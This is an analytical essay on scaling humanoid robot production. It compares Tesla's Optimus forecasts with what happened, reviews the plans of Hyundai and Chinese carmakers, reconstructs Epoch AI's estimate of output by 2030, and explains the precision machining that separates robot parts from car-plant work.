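By October, the open problems with Optimus included its hands, its reliability and working life, and supplies of rare-earth magnets from China. Musk hopes to solve the remaining design problems by the end of 2027 and deliver robots to outside customers after that. He also said in July that Tesla would run out of AI chips for Optimus unless it built its own chip plant, a project called Terafab. Terafab's sites are in Texas, and the main plant is in the early stages of construction.

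If Musk is right about the causes, they have little to do with the Fremont building. The factory floor was ready within months, but Tesla expects to take more than a year to get the parts and process right.

### Tesla's record on its own targets

Tesla has made many forecasts about Optimus, and enough of them have now come due to compare them with events.

In January 2025 Musk predicted that Tesla would make about 10,000 Optimus robots that year, according to the electric-car news site Electrek. Tesla also planned to make 5,000 in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026, but in autumn 2025 Musk reportedly gave up on the 2025 target, mainly because of trouble designing the hand, according to the investor service Longport. In January 2026 he admitted that no Optimus was doing useful work in Tesla's factories. A few months later he refused to give any target for 2026 and said, "It is impossible to predict these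 things."

Tesla also cannot reach the 50,000 robots for 2026. When it announced the start of production on 21 October, ten weeks of the year remained, so it would have needed to make 5,000 robots a week. Even if it had made 900 a week, the top end of "hundreds", for the whole second half of the year, the total would have been only about 23,000.

| Date | What Musk or Tesla forecast | What happened |
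|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 10,000 robots in 2025 | Missed |
| 2025 | 5,000 robots in 2025 | Dropped during the year |
| 2025 | 50,000 robots in 2026 | Almost certain to fail by a wide margin |
| January 2026 | Show the third-generation robot by the end of March | Delayed |
| January 2026 | End the Model S and X in the second quarter | Done in May |
| January 2026 | Start the first robot line before the end of the year | Done by October |
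| October 2026 | 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027 | Open |
| December 2026 | A useful robot, made at scale, around the last quarter of 2027 | Open |

Tesla stopped making cars in the space, cleared it and started the new line on schedule, but it was late with the robot's design and fell far short of its production targets. This is what one would expect if carmakers are good at refitting buildings and the robot itself is the hard part. It is also a reason to trust Tesla's construction dates more than its output targets.

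Tesla's dates for volume production have also changed. On a 2025 earnings call, Musk said he would be "shocked" if Tesla was not making 100,000 robots a month in 60 months, according to the Tesla news site Teslarati. That is a rate of 1.2 million a year in 2030. After missing the 2025 targets, he set an aim of 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, almost the same rate more than two years sooner. Bank of America projects 1.2 million humanoids in 2030 from all makers, so its analysts presumably expect Tesla to fall well short of even the 2030 target.

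At the annual meeting on 3 December, Musk was still aiming for 1 million robots a year at Fremont, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026). He guessed that Optimus could eventually bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue, but stressed that this was a rough figure. He said customers could probably have the robot "in about a year", but Tesla has set neither a price nor a delivery date, according to Fakti.bg's *Musk announces new timelines for robotaxis, Optimus humanoid and Tesla chips*.

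Musk said at the meeting that the cost of making Optimus was approaching the cost Tesla expects for the Cybercab, its two-seat car without a steering wheel. Tesla takes orders for the Cybercab at USD 29,990, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). A robot that weighs about 70 kg would then cost roughly as much as a small car, more than ten times the USD 2,000 that Todd hopes for if factories make a billion robots a year.

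### The larger plant in Texas

Tesla plans to reach its highest output with a new plant rather than a converted one. It is putting up a building next to its car factory in Austin, Texas, for a second robot line with a stated long-term capacity of 10 million robots a year. If Tesla built both lines as announced, the new plant would make ten of every eleven robots.

The Austin line will make a later version, Optimus 4, while Fremont makes Optimus 3. Tesla intends to make even more of the parts itself in Austin, including some circuit boards, according to the summary of the July call in Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). According to the same summary, Tesla warned that volume production will be extremely hard.

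The building will have more than 650,000 square metres of floor space, about one and a half times as much as Tesla's car plant in Shanghai. The Russian article with the weekly output figure puts a first small run of robots before the end of 2026 and volume production from summer 2027, whereas Musk said in April that production would probably start around summer 2027. Musk's date is easier to believe, since about 65% of the building's frame was up by 18 November, which leaves little time to install a production line by the new year.

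Tesla has not published a separate cost for either robot plant. It expects to invest more than USD 25 billion in 2026 across cars, batteries, chips, computing and robots, and spent USD 5.8 billion of that in the second quarter, more than twice as much as in the first. Few carmakers could afford to spend this much, especially while also paying for new electric models.

Tesla probably had several reasons for constructing a new building. The Model S and X space at Fremont is limited, the company owns a lot of land in Texas, and engineers can lay out an empty building around the robot. Tesla has more experience of conversion than any other carmaker, yet it sees conversion as a way to get started and intends to do most of its growing in new buildings.

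### Hyundai and Boston Dynamics

Hyundai Motor Group, the South Korean company that owns the Hyundai and Kia brands, plans to make robots in a new factory. In 2021 it bought control of Boston Dynamics, the American company that makes the Atlas humanoid. In August 2025 it added a factory with a stated capacity of 30,000 robots a year to its US investment plans, and at the CES trade show in January 2026 it said it would reach that capacity in 2028. Neither announcement involved refitting a car line.

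Until the factory opens, Boston Dynamics makes Atlas at its headquarters near Boston. The company said in January that it had committed all its 2026 robots, with the first going to a Hyundai training centre for robots and to the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. It did not publish a number, but these two customers suggest dozens or hundreds of machines. Boston Dynamics also sells a four-legged robot and a wheeled machine that unloads boxes, so humanoids may account for only part of the 30,000.

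Hyundai Mobis, the group's parts maker, is to supply the actuators. Mobis already mass-produces motors, steering and brakes for cars, so it is applying skills from the car business even though no assembly line is switching products. Boston Dynamics also gets a large supplier that is ready to build the new parts, which Musk says Tesla lacked.

Hyundai plans to use Atlas robots in its own car plants, starting in 2028 at its factory near Savannah, Georgia. They are meant to sort parts into the order the assembly line needs at first, and to assemble components from 2030. Hyundai is enlarging the factory to make more cars. At Tesla's Fremont factory, by contrast, robot production replaced two car models.

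Hyundai's stated capacity for 2028 is 3% of Tesla's goal for Fremont, although Hyundai is a much bigger carmaker. Hyundai may be cautious about demand, or more realistic about how fast anyone can make a new machine of this kind. Tesla's results in 2025 and 2026 fit Hyundai's lower number better.

### The Chinese carmakers

Several Chinese carmakers are developing humanoids, and most have made only prototypes or small batches. XPeng, an electric-car maker in Guangzhou, is among the most ambitious. In November 2025 it presented a new version of its robot, IRON, and said it aimed for mass production by the end of 2026. Chinese press reports in early 2026 described a separate new robot plant in Guangzhou.

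XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, said that in trials in the company's own car plants, a robot hand that tightened screws wore out in about a month, and replacing it cost more than paying a worker. He planned to start the robots in jobs such as receptionist, tour guide and shop assistant. XPeng knows car factories well, so its choice to start elsewhere casts some doubt on plans that count on carmakers to buy the first large batches.

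The figures for the others are less reliable:

- BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, had a plan for 1,500 humanoids in 2025 and 20,000 in 2026, according to press reports in 2025. BYD did not publish these targets itself, and there is no dependable count of what it has made.
- GAC, a state-owned group also based in Guangzhou, showed a robot called GoMate in December 2024. It moves on wheeled legs, and the company planned small batches for 2026.
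- Chery, a large exporter, has a robotics affiliate, AiMOGA, whose humanoid Mornine greets customers in car showrooms. Reported deliveries in 2025 were in the low hundreds.

None of these plans involves clearing out an existing car line. Small batches need only a workshop, and XPeng's larger project is a new building.

The Chinese companies that have made thousands of humanoids are robot specialists. Unitree reported shipping more than 5,500 in 2025, and AgiBot, a start-up in Shanghai, announced its 5,000th robot that December. Neither had a car factory to convert, and neither needed one, because workers can assemble a few thousand light robots a year at benches in an ordinary industrial hall.

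China would be the obvious place to try converting car plants to make humanoid robots. By the IEA's figures, its plants could make about 33 million more cars a year than they do, which is more than any other country's total output. Local governments own stakes in many of the carmakers and want to keep plants open. If a lack of factory space were holding back humanoid production, Chinese companies would have good reason to put robot lines in some of the unused space, but the projects they have announced so far do not do that.

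## The bottom-up estimate of a few million robots a year by 2030

Tesla and Hyundai have announced goals for single factories, and neither has published the calculation behind its number. In their April 2026 report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière use growth rates, factory floor space and component supplies to estimate how many humanoids all the world's robot makers could produce. They arrive at a few million a year by the end of 2030, or perhaps 10 million. Even 10 million is a hundredth of the billion a year that Todd and Shulman expect from the car industry.

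### The scenario

Denain and Rivière suppose that humanoids become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, and that buyers then want as many as factories can make and have enough money to buy them. This is a demand shock, a sudden and very large rise in demand like those that war brings. They ask how fast the world could be making humanoids three years later, at the end of 2030.

The estimate is an annualised rate, meaning output in the last weeks of 2030 scaled up to a full year. Factories would make fewer robots than that during 2030 itself. If output were doubling every six months, they would make a little over half as many.

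They also assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the whole expansion. They leave out AI that directs the work better than people could and mostly leave out robots that help build more robots, deferring the effect of robot labour to later research.

These assumptions explain much of the gap between this estimate and the faster forecasts. Shulman and Kokotajlo expect faster production because AI would plan the work and guide each worker. In *AI 2027*, American companies make a million robots a month by mid-2028, when Denain and Rivière expect most robot makers to still be building plants. Kokotajlo also gave feedback on the Epoch report, and Romeo Dean, one of his co-authors on *AI 2027*, supplied ideas for its count of components.

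### Growth after a shock: 10 to 30 million

Denain and Rivière make the estimate in two ways. In one, they project recent growth forward and speed it up by as much as past shocks sped up other industries.

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months from its 2025 level of 16,000 robots, it would reach about 75 million a year by 2031. The bottom-up estimate treats this extrapolation as speculative and assumes instead that the doubling time lengthens to nine months by the end of 2027. Under that assumption, output would be about 200,000 a year when the shock arrives.

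They looked at cases such as American tanks in the Second World War and small drones in the war in Ukraine. In the most comparable ones, the factor by which output grew each year rose by 1.4 to 2.2 times after the shock. The calculation for humanoids can be reconstructed:

- Doubling every nine months means growing 2.52-fold a year.
- A shock raises that to between 2.52 × 1.4 = 3.53 and 2.52 × 2.2 = 5.54.
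- Over three years, output grows between 44-fold (3.53³) and 170-fold (5.54³).
- Starting from 200,000, that gives 9 to 34 million a year, which they round to 10 to 30 million.

The result depends heavily on the assumed doubling time of nine months. The same steps give about 4 to 17 million with a doubling time of 12 months, and 35 to 136 million with one of six months. Nobody has good evidence for any of these rates, because the industry is only a few years old.

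Even without a shock, the assumed nine-month doubling time would take production from 200,000 robots a year to 3.2 million in the three years to the end of 2030, well over twice Bank of America's projection of 1.2 million. The shock then multiplies the 3.2 million by 3 to 11.

Forecasts of humanoid output have so far been both too low and too high. ABI Research's *Humanoid Robot Market Value* (2024) forecast 1,000 robots in 2025, but Epoch counted 16 times as many. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) forecast 38,000 shipments in 2030, and the industry passed 10,000 in 2025, two years early. Musk, by contrast, predicted far more robots than Tesla made.

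Denain and Rivière do not know whether the historical cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic a guide to robot production. Demand for a machine that can replace most manual workers might be much larger than demand for tanks, so companies would spend more to remove obstacles. But nobody in a commercial boom could order whole industries to switch production the way wartime governments could.

### Counting plants and parts: 1.5 to 10 million

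The other estimate starts from what a robot maker needs (a building, workers and components) because growth rates do not show which of these would run out first.

Denain and Rivière expect a robot maker in China to need six to nine months to build and equip a new factory if money is not a constraint, and Western companies to need two years or more unless they convert a car plant. If the shock came at the end of 2027, new Western factories would open around the start of 2030 at the earliest, so most of the early growth would have to come from China or from converted plants.

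Precision reducers are the only component that looks likely to keep output below a million humanoids a year. If robot makers bought the world's whole current supply of reducers, they could make about 500,000 humanoids a year. On current plans, reducer makers should at least double their output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. After a shock, Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible, which would support 5 to 15 million a year.

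Their final estimates for the end of 2030 follow these figures closely:

| Humanoids a year | Their judgement | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable | About what reducer makers already plan for |
| 5–10 million | Plausible | Aggressive expansion by reducer makers, and several waves of new factories open on time |
| Above 15 million | Only if things go unusually well | Very fast reducer growth, and probably simple hands |

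The lowest range doesn't require reducer makers to add more output than they probably would without a shock. It is therefore the most secure part of the estimate, provided that robot makers can outbid the industries that buy reducers today. The upper ranges depend on the 10- to 30-fold increase, which is a judgement about how Chinese suppliers would respond. Denain and Rivière point out that Chinese companies accept low margins and invest aggressively, as they did in solar panels and batteries.

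The two estimates differ mainly because of delay. The growth calculation assumes output speeds up on the day of the shock and compounds that faster growth for three full years. In a real expansion, robot makers would spend much of 2028 constructing buildings and installing machines, and the reducer shortage would ease only after the first year or so. That would leave about two years of production at full speed.

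Adding this delay to the growth calculation removes most of the difference. If output kept growing at its old rate through 2028, it would reach about 500,000 a year. Two years of growth at the faster rates would then take it to 6–15 million, almost the same as the 5–15 million that reducer supply would allow. The agreement is encouraging but partly luck, because the ranges would not match with a different doubling time.

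Four-legged robots could also take some of the reducers. Denain and Rivière expect 8 to 15 million four-legged robots a year in the same scenario, each with four planetary reducers, compared with six in a humanoid. Making 5 million humanoids and 8 million four-legged robots would require 62 million planetary reducers, about 20 times today's output. The top of both ranges would require 120 million, or 40 times today's output. That is more than the increase they consider plausible, so their high estimates for the two kinds of robot probably cannot both come true.

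### The floor space behind 10 million robots

Denain and Rivière work out how many factories the world would need by starting from one in Salem, Oregon, where Agility Robotics makes Digit, a two-legged robot that moves plastic crates in warehouses. The company began in a renovated warehouse of 16,000 square feet and moved to Salem for more room, according to Salem Reporter's *Salem factory will start producing humanoid robots by the end of* (2024). The Salem factory, RoboFab, has 70,000 square feet, or about 6,500 square metres.

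Agility's target for RoboFab is 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière suspect that this is too high and take 60% of it:

- 6,000 robots ÷ 70,000 square feet = about 0.09 robots per square foot a year.
- 10 million robots ÷ 0.09 = about 110 million square feet, or some 10 square kilometres.
- They compare that to about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

The bottom-up estimate puts car factory output at about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, similar to its figure for robots. It uses this similarity to support the robot figure, and also reports a similar density at a plant that makes four-legged robots.

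RoboFab has never come close to making 6,000 robots a year. When it announced the factory, Agility Robotics expected to be able to make hundreds of robots in the first year and eventually more than 10,000 a year (*Opening RoboFab*, 2023). Three years later, 10,000 is still the factory's designed capacity, not its output (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand*, 2026).

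Denain and Rivière put Agility's current output at 150 to 500 robots a year, which may be too high. Its Digit robot already carries crates for customers such as Amazon and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing company, according to Begeek's *Agility Robotics défie Tesla avec son hub géant à Fremont* (2026). But Agility's revenue in 2025 was only about USD 1.8 million, according to Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026). At the USD 8,500 a month that Agility plans to charge for its next model, that would pay for about 18 robots for a year. Customers may have paid less for the older model, and Agility may keep many robots for its own tests, but with so little revenue it seems unlikely to have sold hundreds.

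Agility has few orders to fill, so its low output does not prove that RoboFab is too small. According to GeekWire, its order book of more than USD 300 million comes from one contract for 1,000 robots over three years. That contract would use about 3% of RoboFab's designed capacity.

Agility's own plan is also slower than the density figure suggests. According to The Robot Report, the company expects about 800 of the new robots in 2027, 7,000 by 2030 and up to 25,000 by 2035. These seem to be totals in service, because the article multiplies the 2035 figure by the yearly subscription price. Going from 800 to 7,000 takes about 2,000 new robots a year, a third of the output that Denain and Rivière assume. A demand shock would bring more orders, but nobody has tested whether RoboFab could make 6,000 a year.

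Tesla's plans for its new building in Austin imply a very different density. The building will have about 7 million square feet, and Tesla's stated long-term capacity for it is 10 million robots a year. The table shows the floor space that 10 million robots would need at each density.

| Basis | Robots per square foot a year | Floor space for 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| RoboFab at 500 robots a year | 0.007 | 1,400 million sq ft |
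| RoboFab at 6,000, as Denain and Rivière assume | 0.086 | 117 million sq ft |
| RoboFab at its target of 10,000 | 0.143 | 70 million sq ft |
| Tesla's Austin building at its stated capacity | 1.43 | 7 million sq ft |

The second row differs slightly from their 110 million because they rounded the density first. The highest figure is 200 times the lowest, and no company has achieved any of the three larger densities with humanoids. Tesla's density is the hardest to believe because the company plans to make more of the parts itself in Austin, which takes up extra floor space.

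Overestimating the density would matter more than underestimating it. If factories can fit in many more robots than Denain and Rivière assume, reducers would still limit the total and their answer would hardly change. If the true density were a tenth of theirs, making 10 million robots would take some 200 very large factories, more than companies could build in three years.

The estimate also leaves out suppliers' buildings. Agility presumably buys most of its motors, bearings and chips, and a 20-fold increase in reducer output would need new factories. Denain and Rivière treat reducer supply separately but do not add its floor space or workers to their totals.

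### The workers

Denain and Rivière estimate that 2,000 people can build one very large Tesla factory, so 20 factories would take 40,000. They base their estimate of operating staff on that number. Battery factories employ about as many people as it took to build them, which would mean 40,000 staff. Car plants employ two to three times as many, which would mean 80,000 to 120,000. Their working range is therefore 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff for 10 million robots a year.

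Agility's plans imply a much larger workforce. The company expects to employ 500 people at the 70,000-square-foot RoboFab at full output. At that ratio, 110 million square feet would need about 790,000 people, more than six times the top of the range. Denain and Rivière mention that RoboFab's staffing would give a higher total, but they expect larger factories to need fewer people per square foot.

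They are probably right that bigger plants would save labour, but their range requires a large saving. If 500 people each worked 2,000 hours a year and together made 6,000 robots, each robot would take about 170 hours of work. Their range implies 8 to 24 hours. Carmakers have cut labour to a few dozen hours per car, but only after decades of practice on designs that change slowly.

The range also seems too low judging by Tesla's Texas factory, which has about 10 million square feet of floor and about 20,000 workers. At that ratio, 110 million square feet would need some 220,000 workers, nearly double the upper estimate.

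Even so, labour would probably not be the limit. Most of the jobs need no advanced skills, so companies could train people while the buildings go up, and the world's car industry already employs millions of workers with similar experience. Robots could also take over a few of the jobs early on, which the Epoch estimate leaves out. When Agility Robotics announced RoboFab, it said that its Digit robots would move crates inside the factory, though this saves little labour.

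### Whether the shock comes in 2027

All these ranges depend on robots being able to do most manual work by the end of 2027. Musk currently expects Tesla to be making a useful Optimus at scale around the last quarter of that year, so the scenario fits Tesla's plans, but the company has missed most of its dates for the robot itself. *Where Autonomy Works*, an earlier report by Rivière and Denain (2026), warns that a robot can seem to have mastered a task in a demonstration and still fail at it in real use.

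Along with the production report, they released a set of questions on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. In October 2026, its forecasters expected robots on sale to be able to assemble IKEA furniture by themselves in November 2029 and build a personal computer in February 2030. They expected a general-purpose robot that can build a small house in August 2032. Only 16 to 32 people had answered each question, so the dates are rough.

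If those forecasters are right, a shock at the end of 2027 looks about two years too early, and output in 2030 would probably be close to the no-shock path of 3 million or less. Demand for robots to do simpler work could still jump sooner. Denain and Rivière expect warehouses and light manufacturing to buy the first large batches, and robots can do much of that work without skilful hands.

The assumption of unlimited money has more support. The same Metaculus forecasters gave a 60% chance that a company or government will launch a USD 500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. However, only 21 people had answered, and a project launched in 2030 would come too late to add much to that year's output.

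Rivière also forecasts on Metaculus. In *Laborers and Movers*, which covers one American occupation group, he wrote that "if you want to make 7M jobs disappear, you need a lot of robots". At one robot per job, 7 million robots would take two to five years to make at the rate he and Denain call clearly achievable, and about a year at the rate they call plausible.

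## The case that little of a car plant carries over to robots

Denain and Rivière treat a car plant as the closest existing equivalent of a humanoid factory. The engineering objection is that this holds only for final assembly. Most of the expensive machinery in a car plant shapes, joins and paints a metal shell that a robot doesn't have. A robot maker mainly needs machines that make small, very accurate gears and screws, and car assembly plants don't have those machines.

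### What each shop offers a robot maker

Car presses are far larger than robot parts need. *Analysis of Tool Geometry for the Stamping Process* describes the six operations that form a bonnet from 0.9 mm steel. The first uses a force of 4,160 kilonewtons, the weight of more than 400 tonnes. A humanoid's covers are mostly small plastic mouldings or fabric, and its frame consists of short cast or machined pieces. A robot maker could stamp brackets and battery trays on a car press, but a much smaller press would do the job with cheaper dies.

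The body shop looks more useful, because technicians can reprogram its robot arms, which could stack crates or load machines with new grippers. But carmakers choose arms that can swing a heavy welding gun around a car body, and these are far too big to fit a 50-gram gear into its housing. The clamps and fixtures around them would be scrapped.

Robot makers can mould the colour into plastic parts and coat small aluminium ones in batches, so a company converting a car plant would probably remove the paint shop. The gigapress is also a poor fit, since a single shot can use more aluminium than an entire humanoid weighs. Smaller die-casting machines, like those that make gearbox housings, suit robot limbs well, but they are usually in other plants.

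McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts structural parts at 5 to 10% of the cost of a humanoid's components and actuators at 40 to 60%. Even if a car plant's press, body and paint shops could make the robot's whole structure, they would account for at most a tenth of the component cost.

Much more of final assembly carries over. A car line already has powered screwdrivers that record how tightly they fasten each bolt, and a delivery system that brings thousands of different parts to the right station in the right order. Building a robot with 10,000 unique parts requires both. It doesn't require conveyors that carry two tonnes, and much of the work would move to benches or small carriers.

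Battery and motor lines carry over in part. A robot's pack of about 2 kWh is closer in size to an electric scooter's than to a car's, so the lifting gear is useless, but workers would test cells, weld connections and check for leaks in much the same way. A car's drive motor weighs tens of kilograms and often has windings of thick copper bar, while a joint motor can fit in one hand and is wound with fine wire. The most similar motor in a car is the small one that assists the steering, which carmakers usually buy from a supplier.

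The building, loading docks, power connection and staff all remain useful. Welding and paint ovens draw a lot of electricity, so a converted plant would probably have power to spare. Its technicians, planners and quality engineers know how to run a line that stops if one part is missing. At Fremont, Tesla scrapped the car lines but kept the building.

### Millimetres and micrometres

Car bodies are less accurate than they look. In the early 1990s, American carmakers' bodies varied by 5 or 6 mm, while Japanese makers' varied by 2 mm or less. *A Systems Solution to a Quality Problem in Auto Body Manufacturing*, an account from ATP, a US government programme that co-funded industrial research, describes how five Chrysler and General Motors plants reached 2 mm by 1995.

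Single parts have tighter limits. Zheng, Litwa and colleagues (2021), in *Tolerance optimization for sheet metal parts based on joining simulation*, simulated a reinforcement for a Mercedes-Benz body whose flanges had to stay within 0.5 mm of their intended position. They found that the tolerance range at two of the joints could be loosened from 0.5 mm to 1.5 and 2 mm if the range on one flange was tightened from 1 mm to 0.7 mm. Clamps and joints pull much of the error out of thin sheet because it bends, but a hardened gear does not bend into place.

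Robot parts are made to tolerances measured in micrometres, or thousandths of a millimetre. *Flexspline machining for harmonic reducers* gives figures for the flexible cup of a strain wave gear, *Machining of Wave Generator Components on the VLC 350 GT* for the oval plug inside it, and *High-precision Machining of Internal Threads in Nuts and Shafts* for the nut of a planetary roller screw. All three are from EMAG, a German company that sells machines for making these parts. The table compares these figures with those for car parts. The crankshaft and tooth-spacing rows use typical engineering values.

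| Part | Limit on error, in micrometres |
|---|---|
| Whole car body (ATP) | 2,000 |
| Flange of a body reinforcement (Zheng and colleagues) | 500 either way |
| Bearing surface of a crankshaft | 10–20 |
| Tooth spacing, small gear of car-gearbox quality | 7–10 |
| Wobble of a strain wave cup as it turns (EMAG) | 5 |
| Tooth spacing, small gear of strain wave quality | about 3.5 |
| Centring of a strain wave plug (EMAG) | 3 |
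| Thread spacing in a roller screw nut (EMAG) | under 2 |

A car body may be 400 times less accurate than a strain wave cup, but the gears in a car's gearbox are only two or three times less accurate. On the international scale for gear accuracy, each class allows about 1.4 times as much error as the class below it. Gearbox gears are often class 6 or 7, and EMAG gives class 4 for the strain wave cup. Kokotajlo argued in the discussion of Todd's post that cars and humanoids need similar tolerances. That is nearly true of the plants that make gearboxes, but far from true of the assembly plants that people propose to convert.

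Fingers are harder because their parts are small. The finest teeth in EMAG's range are less than half a millimetre apart. If a finger joint has a gear with a radius of 5 mm and 10 micrometres of play, the tip of an 8 cm finger can move by 10 × 80 ÷ 5 = 160 micrometres, or about a sixth of a millimetre. A robot can still pick up a box with that much slack, but threading a needle would be difficult. Good software and cameras can correct some of the error, and hands that use tendons, like NEO's, need fewer gears in the fingers.

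### How factories cut a strain wave gear

The cup, or flexspline, is the hardest part of a strain wave gear to make. It may be only 25 mm across, with 100 to 400 teeth around the rim and a wall less than a millimetre thick. EMAG describes the process roughly as follows:

1. A lathe turns a blank of strong alloy steel to its rough shape.
2. Heat treatment hardens and tempers the steel, with a spell in liquid nitrogen to finish the hardening.
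3. A lathe cuts the hardened cup to its final shape, and a bath of hot oil relieves the stress in the metal.
4. A honing tool smooths the inside until it is round enough to serve as a reference for the teeth.
5. A hob, a rotating cutter shaped like a screw with sharp edges, cuts the teeth while the cup turns in step with it.
6. Machines remove the burrs and wash the cup.

Cutting the cup's teeth is delicate work. Ordinary clamp jaws would squeeze the thin wall out of round, so the machine holds the cup from inside on a mandrel that expands evenly under hydraulic pressure. The magnets in the machine's motors pull slightly unevenly, which would spoil the teeth if control software didn't cancel the effect. The cutter, called a hob, matters as much as the machine. According to *Profile Optimisation of a Solid Modular Hob in the Machining of Gears*, only the finest grade of hob can cut class 4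 gears. Polish toolmakers had been making much coarser grades, and gears cut with them needed extra grinding or lapping.

Inspectors then check the shape, spacing and thickness of the teeth, and whether they run true. The teeth are so small and steep that they are hard to measure with ordinary gauges, which is why *A Hybrid Strategy for Profile Measurement of Micro Gear Teeth* combines several methods. The assembled gear needs testing too, and Yu and Gong's *Introducing Kinematic Fundamentals of Strain Wave Gear for Robotic Arm Joint* lists friction, efficiency, stiffness, the torque it can bear and the pattern of contact between the teeth. If a prototype fails any of these tests, its designers adjust the tooth shape and try again.

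JAXA's *Producing high-precision products through a process of processing and measurements*, an undated interview published by the Japanese space agency before 2020, describes the main plant of Harmonic Drive Systems, the company that made these gears common in industry. Skilled staff built most of the plant's 40,000 units a month by hand, machining and measuring each one repeatedly. Newer machines have since taken over some of this work, so the interview shows that the gears are hard to make, but not how slowly factories must make them today.

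Accuracy also affects how long the gear lasts. The oval plug bends every point of the rim twice per turn. At 3,000 turns a minute, that is 360,000 bends an hour, or 3.6 billion over the 10,000 hours that Yu and Gong give as a minimum design life. *Research Progress on Mechanical Properties and Fatigue Failure of Harmonic Drive Flexspline* (Lian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis that attributed one gear's failure after about 500 hours to tiny cracks near the tooth roots and variations in the gear's dimensions. A robot with a fault like that in one of its 12 strain wave gears could need repair within a month of continuous work.

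### How factories grind a roller screw

EMAG's *Machining of Screw Shafts for Planetary Roller Screws* describes how to machine the threaded shaft, which is 11 or 12 cm long in a humanoid. A lathe shapes it, and a drill bores out the centre to save weight. After the shaft is hardened, one grinding machine finishes the thin end, another finishes the thicker sections, and a third grinds the thread.

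The nut is harder to make than the shaft because its thread is on the inside. A typical robot nut is 15 cm long with a hole 2 cm wide. A cutting tool that reaches that far into such a narrow hole bends and vibrates, and the steel is already about as hard as a good file. EMAG supports the tool at both ends, then finishes the nut on a grinding machine. A manufacturer therefore needs many special machines, in the right proportions, before it can make any screws.

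EMAG sells these machines, so it has reason to present the work as difficult and its equipment as the solution. But the steps are standard for hardened precision parts. *Gear grinding*, from the German machine tool research institute Fraunhofer IWU, explains that heat treatment distorts gears, so they usually need a hard finishing step afterward.

### Machine time per part

Todd's estimate measures a factory's output in kilograms, which suits presses much better than gear cutters. A bonnet skin of 1.5 square metres in 0.9 mm steel weighs about 10 kg. If a line of six presses finishes one every five seconds, it handles more than 7 tonnes of steel an hour, or about 1,200 kg per press. If a hobbing machine takes five minutes to cut a 50-gram strain wave cup, it handles 0.6 kg an hour, 2,000 times less than each press.

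Five minutes per cup is an assumption, but any realistic figure gives a huge gap. At that speed, a machine running 6,000 hours a year cuts 72,000 cups, enough for 6,000 robots with 12 strain wave gears each. This step alone would take about 170 machines for a million robots a year, and about 170,000 for a billion. The cups for each robot weigh only 600 grams in total.

Halving the weight of every cup would save 300 grams of steel per robot but hardly any hobbing time, because the machine would still have to cut each tooth. Better machines save more time. EMAG reports that milling the oval plug roughly to shape before grinding it cuts machining time by 30 to 40%.

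The forum reader who wanted a correction for motors and joints gave no numbers, but the difference is large. A battery car has roughly one reducer per tonne, while a 70 kg robot with 22 reducers has more than 300 per tonne. The gap would be smaller for a petrol car because its gearbox contains many gears, but those also come from a gearbox plant.

### Calibration and run-in

The reader under Todd's post who raised full-body calibration also expected each robot to need a run-in. Both points are technically sound. If the shoulder's encoder is wrong by one degree, a hand 60 cm away is out by about a centimetre. A person or program has to find the true zero of every joint and the exact position of each camera, and check that the force sensors read correctly. McKinsey reports that makers of force sensors have automated little of their own calibration, and that robot makers still assemble and calibrate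 sensors from different suppliers themselves.

Running the joints under light load spreads the grease, smooths the gear teeth and reveals early faults. A car gets a shorter version of this at the end of the line, where machines align its wheels and driver-assistance cameras and run it on rollers.

The reader gave no duration for the run-in. If it took 24 hours, a line that makes a million robots a year would have about 2,700 of them on test at a time. At 4 square metres each, they would fill 11,000 square metres, more than the whole of Agility's factory in Salem. A former car plant has plenty of room for this, and robots can run through a test routine without staff. A robot can also do some of its own calibration by watching its hands with its cameras while software works out the errors. Calibration would change the layout of a converted plant but probably wouldn't limit its output for long.

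### Which objections hold

The same reader's main claim, that the supply of parts would limit output before the factory does, is the best supported of all the objections. McKinsey finds that no company yet supplies humanoid actuators the way engine suppliers supply engines, so most robot makers design their own or develop them with a few partners. Suppliers get too few orders to justify dedicated production lines, and without those lines prices stay high, which keeps orders small. An American carmaker would have a further problem because, according to *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* (2026), nobody in the United States winds the actuators that move a humanoid, and the country's effort to build its own drone industry is still incomplete after six years.

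Other parts of that reader's case are too pessimistic. The reader compares humanoids with surgical robots and the chambers of chip-making machines, which cost about USD 3 million, but McKinsey puts the parts of a typical humanoid at USD 30,000 to 150,000. McKinsey also counts 78 actuators in Tesla's Optimus, about a third of the degrees of freedom that the reader assumed. Denain and Rivière point out that even the micrometre tolerances are less of an obstacle than they sound, because reducer factories do not need the clean rooms that chip factories do.

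Kokotajlo's reply is strongest on shared parts, and his list of them is mostly right. McKinsey agrees that motors, magnets, power electronics, bearings and battery cells overlap with the supply chain for electric cars, though robot makers still have to adapt and certify them. Chips and cameras from driver-assistance systems often need repackaging because they are too bulky or use too much power. McKinsey finds little overlap for force and touch sensors. Kokotajlo's list leaves out strain wave gears and roller screws, which McKinsey places among the parts most likely to run short.

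He also argued that an early robot could be crude. It might have thick fingers, work at half speed, stay plugged in and wear out after a year. Research robots give this some support. *AGILOped* (2025) describes a small humanoid with the same off-the-shelf planetary actuator in every joint, at USD 545 each. Each actuator delivers up to 40 newton-metres, enough to hold a 5 kg box at arm's length with a little left over for the weight of the arm. *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (2025) describes a robot with plastic cycloidal gears made on desktop printers. The designers chose cycloidal gears because they spread the load over several teeth and tolerate coarse parts. The robot's 22 actuators cost about USD 3,500 in all.

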